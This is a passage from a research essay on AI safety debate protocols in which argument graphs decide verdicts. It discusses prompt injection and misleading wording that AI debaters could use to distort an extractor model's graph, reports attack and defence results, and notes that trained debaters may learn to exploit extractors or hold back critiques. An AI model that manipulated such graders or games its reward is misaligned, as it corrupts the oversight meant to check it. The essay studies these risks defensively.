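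Challenges would also let Bob expose the decoy that Alice used earlier, a separate claim that the tested steel matched the bridge's. Bob's attack applied to the decoy instead of the test, which left the root at 0.92. With a challenge, he can object to the edge from the decoy to the test by arguing that matching steel isn't an independent reason to believe the test result. If the judge deletes the edge, Bob can attack the test directly and the root returns to 0.66.

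However, each debater still chooses how to break down their own case, and dishonest debaters exploited this advantage in the free-text debates. Simultaneous drafts reduce the advantage, since the honest debater also builds a case instead of only attacking one. But they also produce two graphs with the same root, which someone has to join, and the load test may appear in both in different words.

### A rule that merges two complete graphs

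A fixed rule could combine the participants' graphs. In *On the Merging of Dung's Argumentation Systems*, Coste-Marquis, Devred and colleagues (2007) developed a family of such rules for graphs that contain attacks but no supports or strengths. They reject the rule of keeping every attack that anyone drew, because the combined graph would then include an attack that one participant drew even if the other 999 thought there was none.

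Their method has four steps:

1. Add to each participant's graph the arguments that only others mentioned. For each new pair of arguments, the participant adopts the view of those who knew both, if they all agree. If they disagree, the pair counts as unknown for that participant.
2. Measure the distance between two graphs as the number of attacks to add or delete to make them the same. An unknown pair counts as half a change.
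3. Find the graph closest to the whole group. "Closest" can mean the smallest total distance from all the participants or the smallest distance from whichever participant is furthest away. Several graphs may tie.
4. Decide which arguments the group accepts, for example those acceptable in every tied graph or in at least one.

Coste-Marquis and colleagues prove that the merged graphs keep every undisputed attack and every undisputed absence of an attack. The method therefore limits disagreement to particular pairs of arguments.

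To apply it to the bridge, suppose both debaters agree that the test supports the root. That edge stays fixed because the original method has no support edges. Bob draws attacks from the steel to both the test and the root. The table shows the root's DF-QuAD strength in the merged graph for different submissions by Alice.

| What Alice submits | Root strength, smallest total distance | Root strength, smallest maximum distance |
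|---|---|---|
| The steel attacks the test only | 0.66 or 0.36 | 0.66 or 0.36 |
| The steel is in the graph but attacks nothing | 0.90, 0.66, 0.60 or 0.36 | 0.66 or 0.60 |
| Alice leaves the steel out | 0.36 | 0.36 |

In the first row, the debaters dispute only the attack on the root. Keeping the attack requires one change to Alice's graph, and deleting it requires one change to Bob's. The rule therefore returns both graphs, one on each side of the 0.5 threshold, which identifies the disagreement but can't settle it.

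Under the rule that minimises the maximum distance, Alice can do better by denying an attack that she knows is sound. If she denies both attacks, the rule gives each debater one edge, and the bridge is judged safe in both merged graphs.

Leaving out Bob's point works against Alice, because the method then treats her as having no view on it and adopts Bob's edges. But the method treats Bob the same way when Alice invents a claim. Suppose she adds a claim that the two grades of steel perform alike, and uses it to attack Bob's point. Bob's graph doesn't contain this claim, so the merged graph includes her attack unopposed, and he would need another round to answer it.

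When all the graphs contain the same arguments, minimising total distance amounts to a majority vote on each possible attack. With only two participants, every disagreement is a tie. A tied attack can be either included or left out, so ten of them produce 1,024 merged graphs. An extractor could break the ties by submitting a third graph, but it would then decide every disputed attack by itself.

The method also assumes that everyone can tell when two participants have made the same argument. If Alice writes "the bridge passed a load test" and Bob writes "a load test on other steel went well", someone has to decide whether these are one node or two. Merging can create loops, which DF-QuAD can't handle, although Coste-Marquis and colleagues note that the rule could consider only graphs without loops. *Agrégation de Systèmes d'Argumentation* (Delobelle, Konieczny and Vesic, 2015) reviews this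 and other ways of combining graphs and finds that no existing one has all the properties that researchers had proposed as desirable.

### Correcting an extractor's draft

A third arrangement starts from a graph that neither debater wrote:

1. An extractor drafts the graph from the transcript and attaches the source passage to each node.
2. Both debaters read the draft and propose corrections, such as adding a missing claim, rewording a node, merging duplicates or moving an edge. They cite the passage that justifies each correction.
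3. Each debater accepts or contests the other's corrections, and the accepted ones enter the graph.
4. The judge rules on the contested corrections, and the formula computes the verdict.

Suppose the extractor misses Bob's point and the draft puts the root at 0.90. Bob objects and quotes his sentence about the different grade of steel. Alice can hardly deny that he said it, so the node goes in. They still have to agree on where its edges go.

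Bob wants his point to attack both the test and the root, which would put the root at 0.36 and win him the debate. Alice wants it to attack only the test, which would put the root at 0.66. An attack on the root alone would put it at 0.60, and neither debater would propose this because each has a better option. But the judge may consider it, and some extractors would draw it because they search first for claims that bear directly on the conclusion.

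Asking Bob what he meant won't help much now, because he knows which answer wins. A copy of Bob from before the draft appeared, questioned as in cross-examination, would have less reason to tailor its answer. The judge can also imagine, as before, that Bob's point is certainly true. If the judge thinks the root should then return to 0.50, the point should attack only the test. A judge who thinks untested steel is a moderate worry might prefer to give that worry its own node and strength, if Bob argued for it.

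The judge should probably make this ruling without seeing the current scores. A judge who knows that one edge would lead to the verdict that the bridge is unsafe can pick the edge that fits a verdict they have already reached. Hiding the scores doesn't fully prevent this, because the judge could calculate them in a graph this small, though that would be harder in a large one.

This arrangement can also deal with unstated premises, such as Alice's assumption that a test on one grade of steel applies to another. Bob could propose it as a premise of Alice's argument, and Alice would have to accept it or disown it. If she accepts it, Bob can challenge it directly, and if she disowns it, she has to explain how the test bears on the bridge without it.

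The judge's work now depends on how much the debaters contest, not on the size of the graph. But a single ruling decides the bridge debate, so the judge still needs to be good at the hardest part of drawing the graph. A weak model could also give a confident reason for the wrong ruling, like the judge that invented a special case for zero in a computer program.

### A graph that the judge can overrule

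The system built and tested in *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the authority differently. Several copies of a language model act as experts and write the arguments. A coordinating model scores the arguments, then acts as a judge that can override the result.

Each expert answers a question, and the experts then argue for and against the answers. Every answer becomes the root of its own tree of attacks and supports. The coordinator assigns the base strengths, a formula computes the final ones, and the answer with the highest final strength wins. The system doesn't add a claim if its wording is too similar to that of a claim already in the tree. This would probably catch some of Alice's paraphrases of the load test, but it could also exclude a sound objection that repeats most of the words of the claim it attacks.

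The coordinator separately judges the answers from a condensed transcript, without seeing the trees or their scores. If its choice differs from the graph's top-scoring answer, the system looks for an edge whose deletion would make the coordinator's choice win. The system deletes that edge only if the coordinator's confidence in its choice exceeds the graph-based confidence in the top-scoring answer by a set margin. The deletion must also bring the graph's scores closer to the coordinator's by enough to justify how much it changes the other strengths.

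Suppose the answer "safe" ends at 0.66 and a separate tree for "unsafe" ends at 0.55. These become about 0.55 and 0.45 when rescaled to add up to 1. The judge reads the transcript and gives "unsafe" 0.80. Deleting the edge from the load test to "safe" returns "safe" to 0.50, so "unsafe" wins. If the change passes the other conditions, the system overrides the original result.

The corrected graph then contains no link between the load test and safety, although neither debater said the test was worthless and the judge may not think so either. The system deleted that link because doing so produced the judge's answer. Jin and colleagues describe the override as a trade-off between matching an outside judgement and preserving the structure that makes the decision interpretable. If the judge overrules the graph, it may be more honest to report both verdicts and the judge's reasons than to edit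 the graph until it matches the judge's verdict.

In tests with GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, the override made almost no difference to accuracy. The reported scores under DF-QuAD imply a net gain of two correct answers out of 2,454 questions across seven sets. The override may have changed more answers than that, since gains and losses cancel out.

The graphs themselves helped more. When the experts disagreed, calculating the final strengths instead of taking the answer with the highest base strength corrected more answers than it spoiled on six of the seven sets. On questions designed to invite common misconceptions, the system scored 88.2%, while the best simpler method scored 82.6%. On medical questions, though, a majority vote of three separate answers scored slightly higher than the system, 82.2% to 81.6%.

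The experts in this system aren't debaters with assigned sides, and none of them gains by distorting the graph. Jin and colleagues call the judge's view structurally independent because it doesn't use the graph. But the same model produces that view and sets the base strengths, so it may underrate a claim in both.

### What courts do with a draft from one side

American trial judges sometimes ask the winning side's lawyers to draft the court's findings of fact. This resembles letting one debater write the graph and having the judge approve it. Appeal courts have spent decades deciding when trial judges may adopt the lawyers' drafts, and LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) collects many of their decisions.

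The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), about alleged discrimination in hiring. The trial judge had written a short memorandum with the essential findings and told the winning side's lawyer to write a more detailed version. The losing side responded to this draft at length, and the judge's final findings differed considerably from it. According to the passages that LLRX reproduces, the Court warned of "overreaching and exaggeration" by lawyers who draft findings after learning that they have won. But it held that even findings copied word for word belong to the court, and that an appeal court may reverse them only if they are clearly wrong. It saw no reason to doubt that the findings in *Anderson* were the judge's own.

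The judge in *Anderson* set the framework first and heard from the loser. In *Clifford v. Klein*, a 1983 Maine case, the judge asked only the winner for a draft, gave no reasons to guide it and didn't hear from the loser. The appeal court set the judgment aside because the winner's lawyer couldn't have worked out the judge's reasoning from such extensive and conflicting evidence.

A judge who reads and edits one side's draft can still end up with inadequate findings. In *Andre v. Bendix* (1985), the judge adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of the winner's brief, including its spelling mistakes. The winner pointed to 94 places where the judge had changed the text, mostly deletions. This convinced the appeal court that the judge had read the brief, but it still agreed that the loser should get a new trial because the findings were inadequate. Deleting passages can remove a lawyer's exaggerations,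 but it can't restore evidence that the lawyer left out. Similarly, a judge who only deletes parts of Alice's graph can't restore a point of Bob's that she left out.

A chance to object does not guarantee that the draft will change. In *Cuthbertson v. Biggers Bros.*, a 1983 discrimination case on Justia, the judge gave the losing side 30 days to object or offer an alternative, then adopted the winner's 24-page draft with inconsequential changes on three pages. Workload is one reason judges rely on such drafts. Alexi's *Can a judge reverse a finding made by the successful litigant* quotes an appeal court that made this point in 1986, in a case where the trial judge corrected the draft almost three years after hearing the evidence.

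These cases support settling the graph before anyone announces a verdict and letting both sides comment on it. They are weak evidence of how often one-sided drafts lead to wrong results, because they include only disputes that somebody appealed. Lawyers also risk professional discipline for misstating the evidence, whereas an AI debater faces no such risk unless its training reward penalizes misstatements.

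### A shared list of issues

In its guide to litigants, England's Commercial Court (2022), which hears business disputes, asks the two sides to write a summary of their dispute together. After the claimant and the defendant have stated their cases, their lawyers draft a List of Common Ground and Issues. It begins with what both sides accept and then sets out the main disputes of fact and law under headings. Neither side should word it to favour its own case.

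If the parties can't agree on the list, the claimant writes it and the defendant can mark amendments. The judge discusses the draft with both sides at a hearing and approves a version, which the court can expand or shorten as the case develops. If anyone doubts the list's accuracy, the parties' original statements of case prevail.

Much of this would suit an AI debate. The debaters could agree on as much of the graph as possible before arguing about the rest, and the transcript could prevail over the graph whenever they conflict. The guide also treats silence more sensibly than tournament debating does, because a claimant who doesn't reply to a point in the defence isn't taken to have admitted it. An argument graph could likewise record that a point of Bob's went unanswered without raising its strength.

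However, the guide tells the parties not to worry unduly about the list's precise wording. They have little reason to, because the list helps the court manage the case, for instance by showing what evidence it needs, but doesn't decide who wins. In a graph evaluated with DF-QuAD, a single edge can decide the result, so debaters would have much more reason to fight over it. They would also have less reason to cooperate. Businesses in court save legal fees by narrowing a dispute, and according to the Commercial Court, judges consider whether parties followed the guide when deciding who pays costs. Debaters in a zero-sum game have no such incentives unless the rules create them.

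The guide describes what the court expects, but it doesn't show that the lists are neutral in practice. Its drafting rule also favors the claimant when the parties disagree, because the judge starts from the claimant's list. In an AI debate, an extractor's draft would be a fairer default.

### Moderators for a shared map

Mark Klein's Deliberatorium, an online system developed at MIT, divides the authority among a much larger group. Participants build one map of a problem by posting questions, possible answers, and arguments for or against them. They attach each post where they think it belongs. Moderators then check that the post is in the right place, makes a single point and doesn't repeat something already on the map, and they either certify it or send it back for changes. Participants decide what to say, but moderators make the final decision on how it fits into the map.

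Moderation is slow because a moderator has to know the existing map to recognise a duplicate, and this gets harder as the map grows. If each check took five minutes, a thousand posts would need more than 80 hours. The Society Library's map of the Diablo Canyon dispute took about 1.4 hours per entry, though that includes research as well as arranging the entries.

An AI moderator would cost much less and could follow the Deliberatorium's approach of checking each post against a few fixed rules and returning those that fail for their authors to fix. This is easier than drawing a whole graph. But the Deliberatorium's participants are mostly trying to map an issue together. They don't gain from entering the same argument five times or overwhelming the moderators with complaints, and no formula turns their map into a verdict.

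### Too many objections

A debater who can contest every node and edge without penalty has an incentive to contest all the ones that hurt their case. Barnes and colleagues noticed a mild version of this incentive. Under their rules, one disputed objection could decide the whole debate, so a debater with a 10% chance of winning would gain from any objection with a better than 10% chance of succeeding. If the judge instead rules on each objection separately, a debater loses nothing by raising a hopeless one, and it still takes up the judge's time.

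The simplest remedy is to limit length. Barnes and colleagues gave each debater 250 characters per round for all objections combined. The Commercial Court also expects written cases to be under 25 pages, and requires permission for more than 40. Limits force debaters to choose their best objections. But if an extractor makes twenty mistakes against Bob and two against Alice, giving both the same limit leaves most of the mistakes against Bob uncorrected.

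Making debaters give up points to object is more flexible. Barnes and Christiano call their version recursion payments. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, that debater loses the points and chooses which claim to examine next. If both would, a random draw picks one of them. Recursion payments were originally used for a different problem, in which a dishonest debater kept returning to the same question so that the debate never reached a claim the judge could assess.

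Suppose a debater gets 1 point for winning and loses 0.05 points for each objection to the graph. An objection is then worth making only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points. This deduction would stop most hopeless objections. Returning the points when the judge upholds an objection would reduce the penalty for correcting real mistakes.

But a fee can also discourage objections that matter only in combination. Suppose the extractor has left out Bob's point. Adding it only as an attack on the test lowers the root's strength from 0.90 to 0.66, and adding it only as an attack on the root lowers it to 0.60. In both cases the verdict is still that the bridge is safe, so Bob wins only if the judge accepts both corrections. If the debaters' rewards depended on the root's final strength instead of the verdict, either correction would increase Bob's reward by itself.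 He would gain 0.24 from the attack on the test and another 0.30 from adding the attack on the root.

### Objections held back until the end

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* reports that critics trained through self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself, saved their most valuable critique for the last turn, when the other side could no longer answer it. The post recommends American policy debate's ban on new arguments in the closing speeches. Policy debate also reverses the order of speakers when the closing speeches begin, so that the side defending the proposal gives both the first and the last speech of the debate.

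In the comments, Elasky suggests recursion payments against the same tactic. If Bob makes a bad objection at the last moment, Alice can pay for another round and explain what is wrong with it. Elasky also suggests that both debaters speak at the same time, so that neither sees the other's last speech before writing their own. Both could still hold something back for that speech, so Elasky would combine this with a rule against late arguments.

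If new points are banned, someone has to decide what counts as new. If Bob said earlier that the test used a different grade of steel and adds at the end that the tested grade is stronger, the addition could be an explanation of his earlier point or a separate one. Deciding which it is also decides whether the graph should have one node or two, so whoever enforces the ban gains some authority over the graph's structure.

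The ban also shouldn't stop debaters from correcting the graph. Bob sees the extractor's draft only after the speeches have ended, so he can't object to an omission any earlier. A workable rule would let him cite anything already in the transcript but not add new evidence. The Commercial Court makes a similar distinction. It may refuse late amendments to a party's case, even when they don't put the trial date at risk, but it keeps revising the list of issues throughout.

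David Africa, the former debating champion, is wary of adding many such rules. In another comment on the post, Africa argues that extra roles and asymmetries could make a protocol harder to analyse in theory and weaken the benefits of self-play.

### A judge with too many disputes

Even sensible objections can overload the judge if there are enough of them. A program can help by finding the disputes that affect the verdict. Jin and colleagues' system already calculates how much removing each edge would change the root. The same calculation could rank the contested edges by importance, and the judge could skip those that make no difference.

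The program has to test combinations of contested edges, not just one edge at a time. In the bridge debate, neither of Bob's attacks changes the verdict alone, so testing them separately would lead the judge to ignore both. Ten contested edges give 1,024 possible graphs, which a computer can evaluate almost instantly, but thirty give about a billion. For larger disputes, the program would need to search for combinations that change the verdict without trying them all.

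None of these remedies helps when the honest debater doesn't know what to contest. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors by picking a number X and stating that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that RSA-2048 isn't prime, and therefore that at least one of those statements is false, but can't say which without finding a factor.

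In a graph, the honest debater would have to choose a node to object to and might choose the wrong one. If a dishonest debater hides one false statement among 1,024 nodes, an honest debater who examines them in random order will examine about 512 on average before finding it. The rules could let a debater object that at least one node in a group is false. But the dishonest debater could make the same objection to a sound proof, and the judge would again have to decide which debater to believe.

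## Can debaters' prose mislead the extractor?

An extractor's draft is a fair starting point only if neither debater can control what goes into it. The extractor has no stake in the verdict, but the debaters whose prose it reads do. If Alice can word her speeches so that the extractor drops Bob's point about the steel, she has structuring authority that nobody gave her. Her influence would also be harder to notice than if she had declared the graph herself, because everyone would then know which edges were hers. The case for an extractor depends on how well it handles text written to mislead it.

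Security researchers have mostly studied the broader problem of prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that makes the model do something other than its assigned task. For example, a hidden line in a document could make an email assistant delete someone's messages. In a debate, structure-level prompt injection is prompt injection or misleading wording that aims to change the nodes and edges of the extractor's graph, rather than the verdict directly.

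A model that judges the prose directly, without an extractor, can be misled too, because it reads the same text. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies on the security of AI judges and found significant vulnerabilities. But a judge that misreads one sentence may still weigh the rest of the debate sensibly, whereas a formula applied to the graph gives a wrong edge its full effect.

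### Three ways to mislead an extractor

Alice could address the extractor directly and tell it what to record. Such an instruction doesn't belong in an argument about a bridge, so a person reading the transcript would probably notice it, and a filter could search for it.

Alice could also imitate text that the extractor expects from another source. She might use the graph's own labels, as though someone had already settled which claims attack which, or she might write a concession and present it as Bob's. If this works, the extractor records the concession as Bob's own move, whereas it would record an ordinary false statement about Bob as Alice's claim, which Bob could attack.

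A debater could also write fluent sentences that the extractor connects wrongly. Any extractor has to work out what words like "it", "that" and "the test" refer to. When Bob says "That used a different grade of steel", his objection counts against the load test only if the extractor takes "that" to mean the load test. An extractor can also draw two nodes for one test because it fails to recognize that two phrases describe the same test.

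Any of these could reverse a verdict. In the earlier version of the debate where Bob also reports cracks, with a strength of 0.7, a correct graph leads to the verdict that the bridge is unsafe.

| What the extractor does | g at the root | Final strength of the root |
|---|---|---|
| Draws the graph correctly | 0.3 − 0.68 = −0.38 | 0.31 |
| Omits the steel, after an instruction or a false concession | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.55 |
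| Draws one load test as two, with the steel attacking only one | 0.3 − 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.164 | 0.58 |

In this example, confusion about which test is which helps Alice slightly more than erasing Bob's objection altogether.

Misleading reference is also the hardest to police. It contains no instruction to the extractor, every sentence may be true, and a program that checks quotations will find nothing wrong. People often write unclear pronouns, so a rule against them would also punish honest debaters. Human debaters have won arguments by using "the iceberg" in two senses, and the honest side struggled to explain the switch.

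A debater may mislead the extractor without intending to, through habits of phrasing that could look like an ordinary writing style. If training rewards a debater for winning the verdict, it reinforces any phrasing that happens to produce favourable graphs, much as it reinforced long critiques in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

### When one participant's text is hostile

The nearest experiment on hostile participants concerns summaries instead of graphs. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used opinions that groups of about five people in the UK had written on policy questions, such as whether Scotland should leave the UK. A language model summarised each group's opinions in a consensus statement. For 62 questions, the researchers replaced one person's opinion with an adversarial text and recorded how often the statement's position shifted between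 agreement, disagreement and ambiguity. They counted only cases in which the original statement had matched the majority view, to exclude those the model had already summarised badly.

They then added defences one at a time to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model:

| Defences | Statements whose position shifted |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector that deletes suspicious opinions | 47.7% |
| The detector, with each opinion converted to a stance and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
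| Both, with the model trained to tally the stances before writing | 20.2% |

The detector caught 99.3% of the adversarial texts and flagged no genuine opinions, yet nearly half the statements still shifted. Since the detector had already deleted nearly all the adversarial texts, it's more likely that the model was bad at working out the majority, a tally that Gudiño-Rosero reports untrained models perform poorly. Giving the model a calculator instead of the extra training reduced the share of statements that shifted to 29.6%. The defended figures use the majority among the remaining participants, so they aren't strictly comparable with the undefended one.

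This is moderately encouraging for argument graphs, because a formula such as DF-QuAD already does the adding up. But the formula can't correct an edge that the extractor has misread. Converting opinions to a structured form, the step most like extraction, improved the result by only about 6 percentage points.

Even without an attack, the defended model's statement took a different position from the undefended model's about 15% of the time. Similar defences in an extractor might change the graphs of some honest debates.

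Evenly balanced groups were the most vulnerable. Without defences, adversarial texts in favour of a policy turned 79.2% of ambiguous statements into agreement, compared with 58% of statements that had originally disagreed. This is worrying because people would mostly use debate for questions that are hard to decide. Texts that gave orders or insisted that no consensus was possible worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics. The experiment is therefore better evidence about instructions than about misleading reference.

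In a debate, an opponent reads every speech and can object to it, whereas the other participants in these groups never saw the hostile text. But the hostile participant wrote only one of about five opinions, while Alice writes half the transcript. The model's task also differed, since it had to state the group's overall position without recording which claim attacked which.

### When a few words damage the graph

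Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to misleading reference in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*. They tested systems that convert documents into a knowledge graph and then use it to answer questions. The graph's nodes are people, places and other things, and its edges are the relations between them. In a 134,072-word text on the Russo-Ukrainian War, they changed 60 words, less than 0.05% of the total. The changes weakened the cues that show when two passages are about the same thing, but left each sentence fluent and its local meaning intact.

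Accuracy on questions about the text fell from 95% to 50% in one system and from 90% to 45% in a second. Replacing words with synonyms, without regard to what the original words referred to, reduced accuracy only to 85% in both systems, so the choice of words mattered.

Counting nodes and edges wouldn't have revealed the damage. The first system's graph had 379 edges before the changes and 390 afterwards, but only 28% of the original edges remained. A detector that looked for unusual phrasing had an F1 score of only 0.04, and one that asked a language model whether the text was contaminated scored 0.11.

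These results have some weaknesses. Wen and colleagues used only 20 to 30 questions per document, so the fall from 95% to 50% is roughly 9 to 14 extra wrong answers. They also didn't compare two graphs of the unchanged text, so some of the lost edges may reflect ordinary variation between runs. The extractor was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

The task also differs from debate in ways that mostly favour the extractor. Nobody reading the altered text had an interest in correcting it, whereas a debater's opponent does. The systems split long documents into chunks, extracted a small graph from each and merged them, which makes references between chunks easy to break. An extractor can, and probably should, read a debate of a few thousand words all at once. The attack was also designed to cause general damage, but Alice needs a particular error, because a random one is about as likely to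 hurt her as to help her. However, she writes all her own speeches, so she has far more control over the text than someone who changes 60 words.

The same researchers could also steer the answers to chosen questions by rewriting facts or tone in the relevant passages, with a success rate of 93.1% on one book. This is less of a problem for the extractor in a debate, because it is the opponent's job to answer false statements of fact.

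Converting text to a graph can give some protection against misleading prose. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added false passages to collections of documents. On one set of questions, the false passages succeeded 88.4% of the time with a system that retrieved plain text and 57.6% with one that built a graph. The model that built the graph often left out part of the false material or favored the accurate text beside it, and the system prioritized well-connected nodes. However, an attack designed for graphs, which planted false relations that many questions depended on, succeeded up to 98% of the time. In an argument graph, the equivalent target would be an edge that much of the case depends on, such as the one from the load test to the root, so these edges deserve the most checking.

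### Which defences stop a false edge

A detector flags text in each speech that looks like an injection. At best, it stops injected instructions, and it may miss those that blend in. In *Blind Spots in the Guard* (2026), Pai compared obvious instructions with hostile text that copied a document's vocabulary and tone of authority. Detection fell from 93.8% to 9.7% with Llama 3.1 8B, and from 100% to 55.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A debater's hostile text would blend in without special effort, because the rest of the speech is also meant to push the reader towards a conclusion.

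Most defences have little to detect when the hostile text contains no instruction. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave a model questions along with documents containing planted falsehoods. The model gave the false answer 81% of the time without a defence and 44–82% of the time with one, depending on which of seven defences was used. An eighth defence stopped almost every attack, but it also blocked so many harmless documents that the system answered none of the ordinary questions correctly. Geng and colleagues conclude that such an attack amounts to disinformation, which neither the model nor the defences can recognise without a way to check the facts.

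An extractor's task is easier in one respect, because it doesn't need to know whether Alice's claims are true. It should record the false ones too, so that Bob can challenge them. But it must decide whether one claim bears on another, and a detector won't flag a sentence that misleads the extractor about this as an attack.

Another defence separates the model that reads untrusted text from the one that acts. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a well-known version, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model plans the work from the user's request alone. Another reads the untrusted text but cannot act. An ordinary program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against fixed rules. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that CaMeL completed 77% of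 the tasks in a standard test under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system. They also report that no attack of the type CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded.

However, CaMeL protects actions. Narisetty and colleagues point out that systems like it don't stop a hostile document from causing a misleading summary, and that CaMeL's designers explicitly set this problem aside. An argument graph is much more like a summary than an action. Separation could stop Alice's text from making the extractor change the formula or announce a winner, but her text could still mislead the extractor into drawing a false edge.

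Tracking who wrote each passage would help against false concessions. A program could require every concession the graph attributes to Bob to quote one of his turns. Alice could then no longer create one by writing it herself, though the extractor might still misread something Bob did say. Having one model read only Alice's speeches and another only Bob's would be a mistake, because the model reading Bob's wouldn't know what he means by "that" when he refers to something Alice said.

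A fixed output format limits the extractor to a list of claims and links with approved labels. This also blocks some injected instructions, because the extractor has nowhere to write anything else. But a false link fits the format as well as a true one. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) shows that a fixed format does little to protect the values inside it. Keuper added a short biased instruction to each of 1,000 conference papers, then asked ten models to review them and return ratings in a fixed form. The five models that always gave valid ratings accepted 99–100% of the papers when the instruction was favourable and none when it was unfavourable. Three models that often gave ratings outside the permitted scale barely changed their acceptance rates. Keuper speculates that following instructions precisely makes models easier to manipulate.

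Rewriting the text before extraction is more promising. In *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026), Pai had one model rewrite financial, legal and general documents in neutral language before another model answered questions about them. The documents contained hostile passages that resembled ordinary professional commentary.

| Model that answered | Attacks that succeeded on the original text | Attacks that succeeded on the rewritten text |
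|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.1% | 3.3% |

Pai suggests that the rewriting removed the tone of authority but kept the facts. Across all the defences in the study, 64.5% of successful attacks produced output with the same form as a legitimate conclusion, so someone who saw only the output would have had trouble noticing the attack.

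For an extractor, one could go further and extract a graph from the original debate and from each of several rewrites, then compare them. If Bob's point attacks the load test in most of the graphs but something else in the graph of the original, the original wording is probably responsible. This is the only one of these defences that could reveal a false edge caused by misleading reference, but Pai tested only rewriting and didn't compare extractions. The rewriting model also replaces "that" with its own interpretation, so if Alice's wording misleads it every time, all the graphs will contain the same false edge and the comparison won't reveal it. Using several models for the rewriting should reduce this risk.

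If several extractors read the same text, they should work separately. In *Blind Spots in the Guard*, Pai found that plain injections became up to 9.9 times as effective when smaller models debated one another, although stronger models resisted the injections when they debated.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests used attacks that did not adapt to the defence. A debater in training would keep changing its prose in response to the extractor, and defences usually do much worse against attacks that adapt.

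Geng and colleagues tested injected instructions on information extraction, which is fairly close to an extractor's work. They compared a plain injected instruction with one that an attacking model rewrote after each failure.

| Defence | Plain instruction succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Score with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| PISanitizer, which removes suspicious text | 11% | 89% | 100% |
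| SecAlign++, which retrains the model | 4% | 31% | 80% |
| PromptGuard, a detector | 28% | 99% | 88% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 24% | 77% | 100% |
| Attention Tracker, a detector | 0% | 1% | 43% |

The model under attack had only 4 billion parameters, so a current extractor should do better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, November 2026) tested much stronger models. Teams of attacking agents shared notes and had up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios to make a model carry out an action unrelated to its task. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries and in 66% after 320. The other six models resisted in only 1–10% after 320 tries. The researchers had switched off the filters that normally surround the Gemini models, so a deployed system might do better.

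The attacker's ability made a large difference. When attackers had up to 150 tries and couldn't see its reasoning, Gemini 4 Argon resisted weaker models in 97–100% of scenarios and another copy of itself in 87%. If people choose a weaker model as the extractor, to save money or because they trust it more, it will face debaters stronger than itself.

A debater gets only one try in any single debate, but during training it could make far more than 320 by arguing thousands of debates before the same extractor and receiving a reward after each one. Changing the extractor regularly would make any one extractor's weaknesses less useful to learn. The debaters probably shouldn't see the extractor's reasoning either. When Kurakin and colleagues let the attackers read the target model's reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance fell from 73% to 61%. Debaters need to see the finished graph to correct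 it, but they don't need to see how the extractor arrived at it.

Defences that don't rely on a model's judgement have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an adaptive attacker, and every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only an ordinary program that checked the model's output before anyone saw it held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, the model in that test had to keep secrets, and a program can check output for a secret it has been given. It can't check an argument graph the same way, because it has no list of the true edges in a new debate.

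Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, ran an adaptive attack on Progent, a defence in which an ordinary program checks each action against a list of permissions. A language model writes the list and can extend it during the task, and the attack tried to trick that model into permitting a harmful action. Progent cut the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. The researchers tried only one adaptive attack, on a small model, and note that it may have been weak. Progent also controls only actions, so it wouldn't catch a false edge in the argument graph.

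*MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes passages unrelated to the question. An attacker who knew exactly how the filter worked succeeded 4.8% of the time on short texts and 23.2% on long ones. The lower rate is encouraging for short debates, but a sentence that confuses two load tests is relevant to whether the bridge is safe, so this kind of filter is not designed to remove it.

All these adaptive tests measured whether a model followed a foreign instruction, leaked a secret or accepted planted text, not whether a debater could learn a style that produces favourable edges. Researchers could test this by training debaters with one extractor, then having an extractor the debaters have never encountered redraw the graphs for the same debates. If the trained debaters' graphs are consistently more favourable with the familiar extractor than with the new one, and the gap was smaller before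 training, the debaters have probably learned to exploit the familiar extractor.

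## Does it matter for the verdict who draws the graph?

Moving one arrow can reverse the verdict on the bridge. Nobody knows how often this happens in real debates, because no study published by early December 2026 seems to have had debaters, a judge and an extractor each graph the same debates. Recent studies vary other parts of the process. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), for example, applies gradual semantics to online discussions and varies how claims get their starting strengths.

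Alfano and colleagues compared two ways of finding edges. When their system used the probabilities a model gave to each label, it marked 45.6% of relations as attacks and 34.7% as supports. When they prompted a model for the relations instead, 32.6% were attacks and 45.6% were supports. Prompting also led to more obvious mistakes, with about 18% of attacks linking two arguments by the same speaker, compared with 7% for the other method. The same debates therefore had more attacks than supports under one method and more supports than attacks under the other, but the comparison didn't cover whether any verdict changed.

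### The closest comparison

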